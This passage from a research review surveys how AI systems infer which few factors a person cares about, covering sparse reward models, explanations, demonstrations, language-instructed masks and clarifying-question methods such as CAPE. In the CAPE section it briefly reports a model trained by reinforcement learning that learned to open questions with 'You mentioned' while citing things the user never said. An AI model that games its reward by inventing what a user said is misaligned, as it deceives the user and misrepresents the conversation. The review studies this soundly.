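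They also trained reward models, which are language models that score responses and learn from people's choices between pairs of them. They replaced each model's last layer with one that outputs a single score, put the ℓ1 penalty on that layer's weights, and measured how often the model gave a higher score to the response people preferred. They used machine-written responses from the rm-static dataset and human-written ones from the SHP dataset.

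| Model | rm-static, no penalty | rm-static, ℓ1 | SHP, no penalty | SHP, ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 60.5% | 61.8% | 60.8% | 62.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 66.8% | 67.7% | 64.4% | 65.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 68.4% | 69.4% | 66.5% | 67.3% |

The gains are consistent but small, between 0.8 and 1.3 points, and they slightly overstate the penalty's benefit because each ℓ1 figure is the best of 13 penalty strengths, while the baseline had only one setting. Still, on rm-static the penalised models beat the baseline on average over a wide range of strengths.

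Yao and colleagues got a stronger result when they froze the rest of Llama-3.2-1B and trained only the 2,048 weights of the last layer. This setup is closer to the situation the theory describes, with few comparisons and many weights. Using a penalty fixed in advance by the 1/√n rule, they report an accuracy gain of at least 3 per cent. On rm-static, the penalty kept about 92 weights with 800 comparisons and about 154 with 3,200. Because this count rises with the data, it is a poor estimate of how many things the annotators care about. A coordinate in a language model's internal vector also need not match anything a person would call a factor.

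### Inferring factors from behaviour

An assistant may have a record only of what a person did, not of choices between listed options. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from such behaviour. The reward is again often a weighted sum of features, and inferring it is difficult because many rewards explain the same actions. For example, an agent that moves from A to B may like B or dislike A (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025, *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*).

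Baimukashev, Alcan and Kyrki (2024), in *Automated Feature Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, developed a way to pick the features automatically. Their candidates are the numbers that describe the system's state, such as position and speed, together with all their squares and products. The method relies on a standard model of behaviour in which an expert is exponentially more likely to follow a path with a higher total reward. The logarithm of a path's probability should therefore rise in line with its reward. The method has four steps:

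1. Estimate how probable each demonstrated path is from how often the expert visits the states along it.
2. Test each candidate separately for how well its total along a path predicts the logarithm of that probability.
3. Keep the candidates with the highest scores.
4. Adjust their weights until a learner trained on the resulting reward collects the same feature totals as the expert.

On CartPole, where a cart has to keep a pole upright for up to 500 steps, a learner trained with the selected features averaged 455 steps. It averaged 115 with all the candidate features, 93 with hand-picked ones, and 8 with random ones. Baimukashev and colleagues suggest that noise or spurious correlations may have caused the failure with all the candidates. On their other two tasks, swinging up a pendulum and a two-link arm, using all the candidates worked about as well as using the selected features. So only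 one of the three tasks provides evidence that selection improves performance, and the experts were trained programs, not people.

*Learning Transparent Reward Models via Unsupervised Feature Selection* (Baimukashev, Alcan and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up on simulated robots, produced rewards with 10 to 20 weights. Two rival methods used neural networks with 609 parameters and scored lower on all four robots with the same limited data. A short list of weights is also easy to edit. Changing one weight raised a running robot's average speed from 0.12 to 0.17, or lowered it to 0.09, although speeds varied so much within each setting that the ranges overlap.

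Baimukashev and colleagues acknowledge that testing candidates separately ignores interactions between them. Step 4 fits the weights together, but only for the candidates that passed the test. For human behaviour, I worry more about step 1. A method that treats frequent states as rewarding could infer that a commuter who spends an hour a day on a crowded tram likes crowds.

The Indian buffet process, named after a story about diners choosing dishes from an endless buffet, is a prior for cases where the number of relevant factors is unknown and several people may share them. In a simple version applied to tenants, the first tenant has a random number of relevant factors, say three on average. The probability that the hundredth tenant cares about an existing factor is the number of earlier tenants who care about it, divided by 100. She also adds an average of 0.03 new factors. Each tenant still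 cares about three factors on average, but the 100 tenants together care about only about 16 different ones.

*Bayesian Nonparametric Feature and Policy Learning for Decision-Making* (Hahn and Zoubir, 2017) describes an earlier inverse reinforcement learning method that uses this prior to select from a list of known reward features. The paper's own model also uses the prior to discover hidden features, but the model learns which actions a person takes rather than what she values. The prior's advantage depends on data from other people or tasks, so it helps less in a cold start.

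The "sparsity" in the title of Shehab and colleagues' paper means that a reward changes only a few times during an episode. Under a separate prior, the rewards at all times are mixtures of a few feature functions, which the algorithm has to discover. This prior is closer to the question of which few factors a person cares about, though each discovered function may itself depend on many things. In a five-by-five grid world, the method recovered two true features, the locations of home and water. The learned rewards also led to near-optimal behaviour when Shehab and colleagues added walls or sticky squares.

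The algorithm needed a very large amount of data for such a small world. In the tests of the prior on changes, the true reward changed five times. The algorithm found about one change from 200,000 demonstrations and needed 8 million to find all five every time. It has to estimate the probability of every action in every square at each of 50 time steps, a total of 6,250 probabilities. With too little data, it found too few changes, never too many. A sparse estimator with too little data can likewise leave out factors that matter.

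### Factors that move together

More data doesn't always help. Suppose every extra £100 of rent on one listings site comes with exactly 5 more square metres, and another tenant prefers lower rent and more space. No matter how many choices she makes there, they will fit at least three explanations equally well.

| Explanation | Weight on rent, per £100 | Weight on area, per m² | Effect of £100 more and 5 m² more | Effect of £100 less and 5 m² more |
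|---|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | −1.0 | +0.1 | −0.5 | +1.5 |
| Only rent matters | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Only area matters | 0 | −0.1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

As long as the site's pattern holds, all three explanations predict the same choices, so even a million comparisons could not distinguish them. Their predictions differ when a bargain is both cheaper and bigger. An assistant that had settled on the last explanation would advise her against it.

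Assuming sparsity doesn't solve this, and here it makes things worse. A hard limit of one factor rules out the truth and leaves a tie between the two wrong answers. An ℓ1 penalty adds up the sizes of the weights, which come to 1.1, 0.5 and 0.1, so it favours "only area matters" because a weight per square metre is a small number. Putting the factors on a common scale first, as statisticians usually do, produces a tie here too. A spike-and-slab prior at least represents the uncertainty. If each factor has a 0.1 prior probability of mattering and the choices rule out only the possibility that neither matters, each probability rises to about 0.53. An assistant that looked at these two probabilities separately could miss that at least one of the factors certainly matters.

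If this tenant valued 5 square metres at exactly the £100 they cost, the two effects would cancel. Her choices would look random with respect to both factors, and we would conclude that neither matters, whichever method we used.

Rent and area are rarely perfectly correlated in real listings, so their weights can be learned, but slowly. If two factors have a correlation of 0.95, estimating either weight to a given precision takes about ten times as many comparisons as it would if the factors were uncorrelated.

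For this reason, the faster ℓ1 rate also depends on a condition. Yao and colleagues require that any change to the weights concentrated on a few factors noticeably alter the predicted choices. Swapping weight between rent and area would barely alter them, which violates the condition. When the condition holds, the guarantee for the ℓ1 penalty covers the weights themselves; otherwise, it covers only the predicted utility differences in comparisons like those already seen. A stricter version of the condition, for three relevant factors and a common scale, requires correlations below about 0.01 between all pairs of factors. Chance alone produces correlations of that size in a sample of 10,000 comparisons.

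The assistant can avoid the problem if it controls what the tenant sees. Showing her two flats with the same rent but different floor areas would separate the two factors. Asking her whether space matters might also work. An assistant that only watches her browse has to wait for the site to list such a pair, and it can't learn whether she cares about a factor that never varies.

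## What do answers, explanations and demonstrations reveal that choices do not?

When the tenant picks flat A over flat B, the assistant learns that A suits her better, but not whether the quiet, the daylight or something else decided it. She probably knows and could tell the assistant. Naming one factor out of 30 can give the assistant almost five bits of information, while a choice between two flats gives at most one. She could also describe the flat she wants, or do part of the search herself while the assistant watches. Most research on these kinds of evidence comes from robotics, where researchers call candidate factors "features".

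### Asking what decided the choice

In *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018) added a second question to each comparison. People watched two simulated car drives, picked the one they preferred, and then said which feature was most responsible for that preference.

To learn from the answer, the car needs a model of how people choose what to say. Basu and colleagues assume that a person usually names the feature that contributes most to the difference between the options, whichever option it favours. A feature's contribution is its weight times the gap between the options on that feature. For flats A and B, quiet contributes 2.5, rent 2.0, daylight 0.8 and everything else nothing. Suppose the probability of naming a factor is proportional to the exponential of twice its contribution. The tenant then names quiet 63 per cent of the time, rent 23 per cent, daylight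 2 per cent, and one of the 27 factors that don't matter to her the rest of the time.

Such an answer is strong evidence that the factor she names matters. In the earlier example, the floor has an inclusion probability of 0.1 and a contribution of 2 if it matters. If she names the floor, and the other contributions are as above, the probability that it matters rises to 0.83. A single choice left that probability at 0.10, and five unanimous choices raised it only to 0.49. If she names something else, the probability falls only to 0.08, because she would usually name quiet or rent even if the floor mattered.

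In the user study, ten students each answered 20 plain comparisons and 20 with the extra question. Basu and colleagues fitted one reward function to each set and showed the students how a car would drive under each function in ten new situations. The students chose the car trained on the set with the extra question 74 per cent of the time, though they had also given twice as many answers in that set. The list had only seven features, including speed and distance to other cars, so the study didn't test whether people can pick a few relevant factors out of many.

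The extra question also seemed to make people's choices more consistent. In a pilot, for the same gap in utility, people would choose the better option 69 per cent of the time in plain comparisons and 94 per cent of the time in those with the extra question. Basu and colleagues suggest that their algorithm may have caused this by selecting pairs that differed on only a few features, which are easier to compare.

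People don't always know what decided their choice. In simulations, letting them answer "I don't know" improved learning. But when the algorithm also tried to predict who would give that answer and used those predictions to choose its questions, it learned much less. The probability it gave to one set of true weights fell from 0.016 to 0.003.

In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) let people tick several reasons for preferring one robot's route, such as "safe clearance" or "shorter path". They collected 350 answers and trained one network to predict both the choices and the reasons. A robot that used the resulting reward alongside its task reward reached its goal in 77.5 per cent of runs, compared with 67.5 per cent for the task reward alone. This comparison does not separate the effect of the reasons from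 that of the choices.

### Learning from what people leave out

Basu and colleagues' model yields only a weak conclusion about the factors a person doesn't name. Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) draw a much stronger one in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*. They argue that people explain their choices in order to be helpful, so someone who says she picked a mushroom for its colour and shape implies that its weight didn't matter. Linguists call this kind of inference pragmatic because it depends on why a person speaks as well as on what she says.

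In their method, a person chooses between two options and also states preferences about individual features, such as whether they prefer the size of mushroom A or of mushroom B. The method fits both kinds of answer with the Bradley-Terry rule and gives them equal weight in training. The answers about individual features show the direction of a preference but not whether it ever affects a decision. The tenant might say she'd prefer a balcony and still never choose a flat because it has one.

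To find out what matters, the method also asks the person to describe which features decided her choice. It then invents new comparisons in three steps:

1. Mark every feature that she didn't mention as irrelevant to this choice.
2. Swap the values of those features between the two options, in every possible combination.
3. Record that she would make the same choice in each altered pair.

If the tenant picks flat A and mentions only the quiet, one of the invented comparisons moves the balcony from flat B to flat A and records that she still picks A. Together, the real and invented choices push the balcony's weight towards zero. With a weight of zero, the model gives each choice a probability of 79 per cent, and the two together a probability of 62 per cent. With a weight of +1, it gives the real choice 57 per cent and the invented one 91 per cent, which lowers the joint probability to 52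 per cent. A weight of −1 gives the same joint probability as +1.

Swapping the features a person doesn't care about produces more data when preferences are sparse. A mushroom in Peng and colleagues' experiments has six features, with three possible values each. If only one feature matters and the person names it, swapping the other five gives up to 31 extra comparisons from a single answer. If three matter, it gives up to seven, and if all six matter, it gives none.

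Peng and colleagues first tested this on simulated people who answered perfectly. The task was a linear bandit, a simple decision problem in which the reward for each option is a weighted sum of its features. They created two reward functions for each of three cases, with one, three or all six features relevant. In every case, the full method learned accurate rewards from fewer examples than learning from choices alone, and its advantage was largest when only one feature mattered. Removing either the feature preferences or the swaps made the method somewhat worse.

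They then used descriptions that real people wrote for flights with eight features. One person wanted to fly American or Delta and liked extra stops, but not long ones. GPT-4 turned each description into a list of relevant features, and the method again beat learning from choices alone across 20 reward functions.

In the final test, 36 people answered 30 questions each about mushrooms, with 12 people for each kind of question. The full method again learned the most accurate rewards, especially when few features mattered. People who described what mattered as well as making choices didn't report significantly more frustration or take significantly longer than people who only made choices, though with such small groups the study could easily have missed a moderate increase in effort. People who had to judge the features without giving a description reported significantly more frustration and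 took significantly longer than those who only made choices.

Peng and colleagues gave participants in this study reward functions instead of asking about their own tastes, and taught them to calculate how tasty each mushroom was. A person who has just read that only colour counts can easily mention colour and nothing else. But the tenant has to work out her own reasons, and she may leave some out.

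### When silence doesn't mean indifference

Suppose the tenant truthfully says she chose flat A because it was quiet, but flat A also had two more hours of daylight. If the program swaps the two flats' daylight hours, flat B becomes better by 0.3, and the program wrongly records that she would still choose A.

Swapping the rent makes Flat A the cheaper flat, so the recorded choice is correct. But she now appears to choose A whether it costs £200 more or £200 less, so the assistant concludes that rent doesn't matter to her. She may not have mentioned rent because she thought it was obvious that she would rather pay less.

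How much the assistant should infer from her silence about a factor depends on how likely the factor was to matter to her and how likely she was to mention it if it did. The table applies Bayes' rule to one factor that few tenants care about and one that most do, assuming that people never mention factors that don't matter to them.

| Chance that she leaves out a factor that matters | Balcony, starting at 0.10 | Rent, starting at 0.90 |
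|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.47 |
| 50% | 0.05 | 0.82 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.89 |

Peng and colleagues' rule corresponds to the first row for the choice at hand. It is a reasonable approximation for balconies but a poor one for rent, which has a high prior probability of mattering to her and which people may leave out as obvious. A second explanation that omits rent adds little if she omits it for the same reason every time. Even the survey respondents who said they had ignored an attribute generally gave it a small but nonzero weight.

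She may also not mention a factor because both flats are alike on it, such as having a front door that locks. Peng and colleagues' method avoids mistaking this silence for indifference, because swapping two identical values changes nothing. They also considered a version that gives unmentioned features any possible value, assuming the person never cares about them. That version could create a flat without a lock and would record that she doesn't mind.

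Demonstrations can also leave it unclear whether a person doesn't care about a feature or wasn't paying attention to it. When she guides a robot arm through a task, the robot can observe which features she controlled and which she let vary. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives the example of a person teaching a robot to carry coffee past a laptop. If the distance to the laptop varies between demonstrations, she may not care about it, or she may have been concentrating on keeping the cup upright. In the paper's model, the demonstrations depend only on each feature's weight, meaning how much she cares about it, multiplied by how much attention she paid to it. Zero weight and zero attention therefore produce the same behaviour, and more demonstrations of the same kind can't show which was the cause.

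Their robot uses the variation to decide what to ask about. A language model first removes features that are unlikely to matter for the task. The robot then compares how much each remaining feature varies in the demonstrations with how much it varies in simulations that either pursue or ignore that feature. It names the feature whose importance is still uncertain and asks for new demonstrations. One weakness is that a feature can look carefully controlled when the scene left it no room to vary.

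Twelve people tried this with a real robot arm. They all knew the cup had to stay upright, close to the table, and away from both the laptop and people. When the robot named the feature it was unsure about, their new demonstrations improved the learned reward by 0.021, on a scale where 1 is the full range of possible rewards. When the robot only asked for more demonstrations, the reward got worse by 0.018. Showing people what the robot had learned didn't help either. The effects are small, and the improvement depended on telling the learning algorithm which feature each demonstration was about. Because everyone knew the laptop mattered, indifference can't explain why their unguided demonstrations failed to teach the robot to avoid it.

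### Combining an instruction with a demonstration

An instruction such as "stay away from my laptop" directly identifies a factor that matters, while a demonstration shows how far away to stay. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) combines the two. A robot arm carries a mug across a table, and 19 numbers describe the scene, including the gripper's position and rotation and the positions of the laptop and a person. A language model reads the instruction and produces a mask, which marks the numbers that matter.

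The obvious way to use a mask is to delete every number marked irrelevant. Hwang and colleagues instead keep all 19 and train the reward to ignore the irrelevant ones. They add random noise to one irrelevant number at a time and penalise the reward function by the amount its output changes:

loss = (misfit to the demonstrations) + λ × (change in reward when irrelevant numbers change).

If the reward were a weighted sum, adding noise between 0 and 1 to the jth number would change the reward by |wⱼ|/2 on average. The penalty would then be the ℓ1 penalty from the methods for comparisons, applied only to the factors that the language model considers irrelevant. The reward function is a neural network, so the match isn't exact, but it helps explain why the method tolerates errors. Strong evidence from demonstrations can outweigh a penalty, but it can't restore a number that the program has deleted.

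The simulation results support this. Each simulated person liked, disliked or ignored each of five features, such as distance from the laptop and the angle of the mug. Hwang and colleagues measured how often the learned reward picked the better of two robot movements. A method that used the instruction but no mask needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations to match Masked IRL. Deleting the irrelevant numbers worked well with perfect masks but poorly with the language model's masks, especially as the number of demonstrations grew. With those masks, Masked IRL kept its advantage over the method without a mask.

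The mask's quality depends heavily on the instruction. To test this, Hwang and colleagues shortened instructions to fragments such as "Stay away" or "Table". They gave a second language model the fragment, the demonstration and the shortest path between the same two points, and asked it to suggest what the person had probably meant. If the demonstration curves around the laptop and the shortest path doesn't, "Stay away" probably refers to the laptop. The model's suggestions included the right meaning 76 per cent of the time.

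| Instruction | Share of marked numbers that really matter | Share of relevant numbers that the mask includes |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 79% | 100% |
| Ambiguous | 53% | 91% |
| Ambiguous, then clarified by the model | 71% | 88% |

Clarifying an instruction removed many irrelevant numbers from the mask, but it didn't recover more of the relevant ones. An irrelevant number left in the mask gives the robot more to learn from demonstrations, but leaving out a relevant one trains it to ignore something the person cares about.

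The perfect score for clear instructions is also little evidence of how well the mask captures features that people care about but don't mention. Each preference in this test involved only one feature, so an instruction that named it left nothing out. Someone who tells a real robot to stay away from the laptop probably also wants it to avoid hitting her, but a mask based on her literal words could leave out her own position.

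Hwang and colleagues also trained and tested the method on 1,200 demonstrations that two experts gave on a real robot. They used each learned reward to choose a movement and measured how far that movement fell short of the best one available. The shortfall with Masked IRL was 45 per cent smaller than with the method without a mask, and 59 per cent smaller when the masks were perfect.

### Asking when a factor matters

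A mask is on or off for a whole instruction, but a factor can matter in some situations and not in others. For example, distance from a laptop matters when the robot is carrying a full cup of coffee but hardly matters when the cup is empty.

In *Context Matters*, Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025) use contextual feature queries to let people teach a robot how a feature depends on context. The robot shows a person two situations and asks which one better respects a particular feature. If the feature is distance from the laptop, she would pick an empty cup near the laptop over a full cup just as close. She can also say that the two situations are equal, which teaches the robot when a feature doesn't matter. For example, if the stove is off, standing near it is as good as standing far away.

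The robot uses these answers to learn a calibrated feature, a version of the original feature that takes the situation into account. With the stove off, the calibrated distance should have the same value everywhere, so its weight has no effect on the robot's choices. The queries don't reveal how much the person cares about the laptop compared with the stove. The robot learns that afterwards from ordinary comparisons, using one weight for each calibrated feature.

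In simulations, robots with calibrated features needed a tenth as many of these ordinary comparisons as rival methods to reach the same accuracy. But they first needed 100 contextual queries for each feature that depended on the situation. The rival methods got the same number of queries for their own preparation, so the test was fair. Still, a person teaching only one task would have to answer more than 100 questions. The effort makes more sense if the robot reuses the features across many tasks.

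The simulated robots also had trouble learning when a feature doesn't matter. When the stove was off or the cup was empty, the calibrated feature sometimes still varied with distance. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues attribute this to random sampling, which produced too few questions about those situations. This is a problem for sparse models, whose main purpose is to identify which features don't matter.

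Twelve people taught a robot how the importance of keeping its distance depended on the sharpness of a utensil and the heat of a stove. After only 25 answers, they rated the calibrated features as closer to their preferences than the original ones, and their ratings levelled off between 50 and 100 answers. Six of them had roughly the same view about sharp utensils near people, while the other six had five different views. A language model's prediction of when a factor matters could therefore be a useful start, but it would be wrong for many people.

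### What each kind of evidence costs

| Evidence | What it asks of the person | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Choice | A quick judgement | Factors that vary together are hard to tell apart |
| Choice plus the deciding factor | One more judgement, and some insight into her own reasons | Smaller factors rarely come up |
| Choice plus a description | A sentence or two | Obvious factors look irrelevant |
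| Demonstration | Physical work or control of the task | Inattention looks like indifference |
| Instruction read by a language model | A sentence, plus demonstrations | The mask can exclude something that matters |
| Contextual feature query | Dozens of judgements about each factor | Too few questions may cover the situations where it is irrelevant |

Demonstrations are physically tiring, but they may not take much more mental effort. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) compared workload ratings from 12 people who answered comparisons about a robot with ratings from 12 others who had guided one by hand. Physical demand averaged 3.8 for comparisons and 31.7 for demonstrations. Excluding physical demand, overall workload was 20.1 for comparisons and 22.7 for demonstrations, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

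The robot told the people answering comparisons which feature it was unsure about and asked them to focus on it. In the same study, this cue reduced their workload and improved the learned reward. But it can hide trade-offs. If the tenant compares two flats only by noise, her choice shows that she prefers quiet, but not how much rent she would pay for it. In simulations where the robot was unsure about one feature, comparisons with a cue helped at first, but the learned reward then got worse as the robot gave that feature too much weight relative to the others. One participant wasn't sure how much to prioritise the named feature over the rest.

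## Which question should an AI ask next when it can ask only a few?

Finding which three factors matter to the tenant, out of 4,060 possible sets, takes at least 12 answers, whether the assistant asks yes/no questions or offers choices between two flats. If each of the three weights could be either positive or negative, learning the signs as well would mean distinguishing eight times as many possibilities, and the minimum would rise to 15.

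Asking about one factor at a time takes much longer. The answer to "Does the balcony matter to you?" will be no nine times in ten, so the assistant can usually guess it and learns only about 0.47 bits on average by asking. If it works through the list in random order and stops at the third yes, it will need about 23 questions on average.

Questions about groups of factors yield more information. If the assistant picks any ten factors, 1,140 of the 4,060 sets contain none of them, so "Does any of these ten matter?" gets a no 28 per cent of the time and yields 0.86 bits. With six factors, yes and no are almost equally likely, and the answer yields nearly a full bit. A yes also doubles the probability that each of the six matters, from 0.10 to 0.20. The assistant can then ask about half of the group, and keep halving until it reaches a single factor. Robert Dorfman proposed group testing in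 1943 to screen army recruits' blood in pooled samples. With well-chosen group sizes, this approach finds the tenant's three factors in at most 14 questions.

A tenant's answer is less reliable than a blood test, though, because she has to consider six things at once. One careless "no" removes all six from the search.

She is also unlikely to put up with 14 questions. Five yes/no answers distinguish only 32 possibilities, so an assistant that knew nothing else would identify the right set less than 1 per cent of the time. If it asked about five single factors at random, it would miss all three relevant ones 57 per cent of the time. Five questions can be enough only if the assistant already knows a lot about tenants. For example, if nearly all tenants belonged to one of 32 equally common types, each with a known relevant set, five ideal questions would identify the type.

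### How well do language models ask?

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about what people want, so they might already have the knowledge needed to choose good questions. Li and colleagues tested 21 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on ten kinds of task, from competition mathematics to social reasoning. Each task had 1,000 pairings of a problem with a simulated user, who answered questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. The models had up to five turns.

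Each model responded under three conditions: knowing nothing about the user, after asking questions, and with the user's full preference profile. Li and colleagues then calculated how much of the possible improvement the questions achieved:

100 × (score after asking − generic score) / (score with the full profile − generic score).

A score of 100 means that asking worked as well as having the profile, and a negative score means that giving everyone the same answer would have worked better. Scores were negative for 61 of the 210 combinations of model and task (29.0 per cent), though 16 of those were within five points of zero and may be noise. The highest score was only 40, for Gemini 2.0 Flash on competition mathematics.

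The models asked only about 1.5 questions on average. Models that asked more tended to match users' preferences better, with a correlation of 0.445, but this doesn't show that asking more would have helped the others. When Li and colleagues forced models to ask two, four or eight questions, extra questions improved the match on social reasoning but worsened it on mathematics and science.

Tailoring a response also made it less accurate. Models solved 65.2 per cent of problems when they ignored the user, 61.8 per cent when they had the full profile and 60.1 per cent when they had to ask. Most of the loss therefore occurred even when models had the full profile and asked nothing.

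The benchmark's answers may be unreliable. A language model decided which attributes were relevant to each task, and three people checked a sample of 20 scenarios with 20 attributes each. Their agreement had a kappa of 0.463, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Li and colleagues report 61.5 per cent accuracy against the majority vote. If that figure describes the language model's labels, it is not far above the 50 per cent expected from random guessing. Some questions that the benchmark counted as being about the wrong attributes may therefore have been reasonable.

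All 21 models date from 2025 or earlier, but newer ones also seem to ask rarely. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (Zhang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on real requests to a commercial assistant. When a request lacked essential information, the models asked about it less than 11 per cent of the time, and larger models were not clearly better. Much of the missing information was about the task, such as what the user wanted done with a text, so this is only indirect evidence about how often models ask about preferences.

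The reluctance appears to be a habit that training can change. Zhang and colleagues trained a model by rewarding each question according to how many missing details it recovered and how well the conversation could go afterwards. The trained model obtained missing information for over 88 per cent of vague requests, without asking needless questions about complete ones. *ProactBench* (2026), which tests whether models notice what a user has left unsaid, reports that none of 16 models passed more than 37 per cent of the tests in their weakest category. It describes this weakness as "a behavioural default, not a capability ceiling".

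Asking about preferences that will matter only later is harder still. *Ask Now, Use Later* (Wu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) gave 20 simulated people a total of 284 standing preferences, such as avoiding crowded or loud events. Eight recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, helped these people with everyday tasks and could ask them about anything. The models then had to act alone on new tasks that depended on the hidden preferences. Telling a model the relevant preference raised its success rate by 62 to 77 percentage points, while prompting it to ask recovered at most 15.5 per cent of that gain. The gain from being told is large partly because the study kept only tasks that a model usually passed if it knew the preference and failed if it didn't. The small gain from prompting is more informative, because it suggests that willingness to ask isn't enough when the list of possible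 preferences is open-ended.

Models can also ask too many questions. *Beyond expert users* (2026) describes a shopping conversation in which a simulated user wants a simple A-line dress without a hood or pockets. GPT-5.2 asks eight questions before checking the catalogue, and 20 in all. In several of them, it confirms again that she doesn't want pockets.

### Learning from other people's preferences

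Bose and colleagues developed a method called CAPE that separates knowledge of people in general from questions to one person. It first studies the complete preference profiles of many other users, to learn which preferences tend to go together. With a new user, it then works as follows:

1. Predict the user's preference on each of 15 criteria from the other users' profiles.
2. Choose one criterion and ask about it. The user answers on a scale from 1 (strongly avoid) to 5 (strongly prefer), or has no preference.
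3. Use the answer to update the predictions for all the other criteria.
4. After five questions, give the predicted profile to a language model, which writes the response.

The predictions come from linear regressions. Each one estimates how the user would answer on one criterion, based on which of the other 14 they have answered and what they said. The regressions for about 400 criteria have roughly 12,000 parameters in total, while the language models that Bose and colleagues compared them with have 8 billion.

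One way to choose the next question is by information gain, the amount by which the answer should reduce uncertainty about what kind of person the user is:

gain(c) = H(z) − average of H(z) after the answer about c.

Here c is the criterion, z is the user's hidden type, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The average weights each possible answer by its probability.

Suppose half of all tenants work from home and half commute. Daylight matters to 90 per cent of home workers and 10 per cent of commuters, while being allowed pets matters to half of each group. The assistant is equally unsure whether each factor matters to a new tenant, so a rule of asking about the most uncertain factor can't choose between them. But her answer about daylight would give 0.53 bits of information about whether she works from home, while her answer about pets would give none. If she says that daylight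 matters, the probability that she works from home rises from 50 to 90 per cent. If fast broadband matters to 80 per cent of home workers and 20 per cent of commuters, the probability that it matters to her also rises, from 50 to 74 per cent, even though the assistant never asked about it.

This rule doesn't count what an answer reveals about the factor itself. If the tenant has a dog, the pet policy may decide the whole search, yet asking about it has zero information gain. The version CAPE uses with its regressions has the same problem, since it counts only how much an answer improves predictions of the other criteria.

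Information gain also doesn't depend on which options are available. Suppose only flats A and B are left, and the assistant knows the tenant's weights on rent and daylight. It gives quiet an even chance of mattering, with a weight of +0.5 if it does. If the assistant doesn't ask about quiet, flat A has an average utility of −6.60 and flat B −6.65, so it recommends A. If it asks, it can recommend A when quiet matters, for a utility of −4.6, and B when it doesn't, for −7.4, which averages −6.0. The question is therefore worth 0.6, or £60 a month in rent. A question about the lift might yield as many bits, but if both flats have one, the answer is worth nothing. Wu and colleagues likewise define the aim of asking as expected usefulness in later tasks minus a penalty for the questions.

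Bose and colleagues illustrate CAPE with two users who ask why someone might walk to work instead of driving. One wants a conversational tone, humour and real-world examples, while the other wants formal definitions, a structured format and comprehensive coverage.

| Question | CAPE asks user A about | Answer | CAPE asks user B about | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Conversational tone | 5 | Conversational tone | 1 |
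| 2 | Humour | 4 | Formal definitions | 5 |
| 3 | Real-world examples | 5 | Structured format | 4 |
| 4 | Storytelling | 3 | Comprehensive coverage | 5 |
| 5 | Analogies | No preference | Precise language | 3 |

User B's dislike of a conversational tone suggests a preference for formality, so CAPE changes its line of questioning after that one answer. It finds all three of B's preferences and all three of A's. A rival model gives both users the same five questions and finds one of A's preferences and none of B's.

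That rival is a language model trained by reinforcement learning. After each conversation, it receives one score for how well its final response fits the user, and it adjusts its behaviour to score higher. With 20 criteria, there are about 1.9 million possible sequences of five questions, and a single score doesn't show which question in a sequence helped. In another example, the model asked eight users with entirely different preferences the same first three questions.

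Bose and colleagues also tried training with a more talkative simulated user. The model learned to begin questions with "You mentioned" and then refer to something the user had never said. The simulated user accepted this, but a real person would probably have objected.

### How much do the questions add?

The table shows how far each method moved from a generic response (0) towards one based on the full profile (100). CollabLLM is a language model trained to be a good conversational partner in general. The population-average method asks no questions and bases every response on the average preferences of other users.

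| Method | Medicine | Mathematics | Social reasoning | Common sense | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted language model | 22.3 | 29.1 | 31.4 | 18.2 | 25.3 |
| CollabLLM | 20.3 | 26.4 | 24.8 | 20.0 | 22.9 |
| Reinforcement learning | 71.4 | 76.2 | 71.3 | 55.2 | 68.5 |
| Population average | 73.2 | 74.3 | 82.1 | 72.4 | 75.5 |
| CAPE | 77.4 | 80.1 | 87.3 | 78.2 | 80.8 |

Bose and colleagues emphasise CAPE's lead of about 12 points over reinforcement learning. But the population average, which requires no questions, beats reinforcement learning by 7 points, so CAPE's five questions add only about 5. The first two methods in the table had no data on other users' preferences, which probably explains most of their deficit.

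Adapting the questions to the user's answers added even less. After five questions, CAPE had closed 24 per cent of the remaining gap when it adapted them and 21 per cent when it picked them at random, so random questions gave seven-eighths of the benefit. On the judge's scale from 1 to 5, random questions scored only 0.01 below the best adaptive rule in every subject, which is no more than the variation between repeated trials. In mathematics, choosing strictly by information gain scored slightly worse than choosing at random.

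CAPE's inferences from the answers matter more. When Bose and colleagues removed the learned links between preferences, so that each answer was informative only about its own criterion, the results stayed close to the population average however many questions the method asked. Changing questions in response to answers is also not enough by itself. In mathematics, CollabLLM changed its questions in 44 per cent of cases, compared with 39 per cent for CAPE, and scored 26.4. The reinforcement learning model never changed its questions in mathematics and scored 76.2.

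The choice of questions may matter more with a real tenant. Five questions cover a third of CAPE's 15 criteria, so even random questions have a fair chance of finding something relevant, but five would cover only a sixth of a list of 30. Bose and colleagues expect careful selection to matter more when the number of questions is smaller relative to the list.

The scoring probably also overstates how well the population average works. It counts only the criteria a user cares about, so a response doesn't directly lose points for including analogies, humour and worked examples that the user is indifferent to. A real reader might find that response cluttered. Following average preferences works less well for choosing a flat, because the tenant can rent only one, and choosing it for a balcony she doesn't care about may mean giving up daylight.

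The published averages also don't show how much the gain varies between users. A response written for the typical user already suits most people, so questions probably help people with unusual tastes, like user B, the most. A 5-point average gain could be a large gain for a few people and almost none for the rest.

The simulated users, however, answer consistently and know exactly what they want. Real people's answers are noisier, so five answers from them may reveal less than five from simulated users. Bose and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test this.

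### When there are no earlier users to learn from

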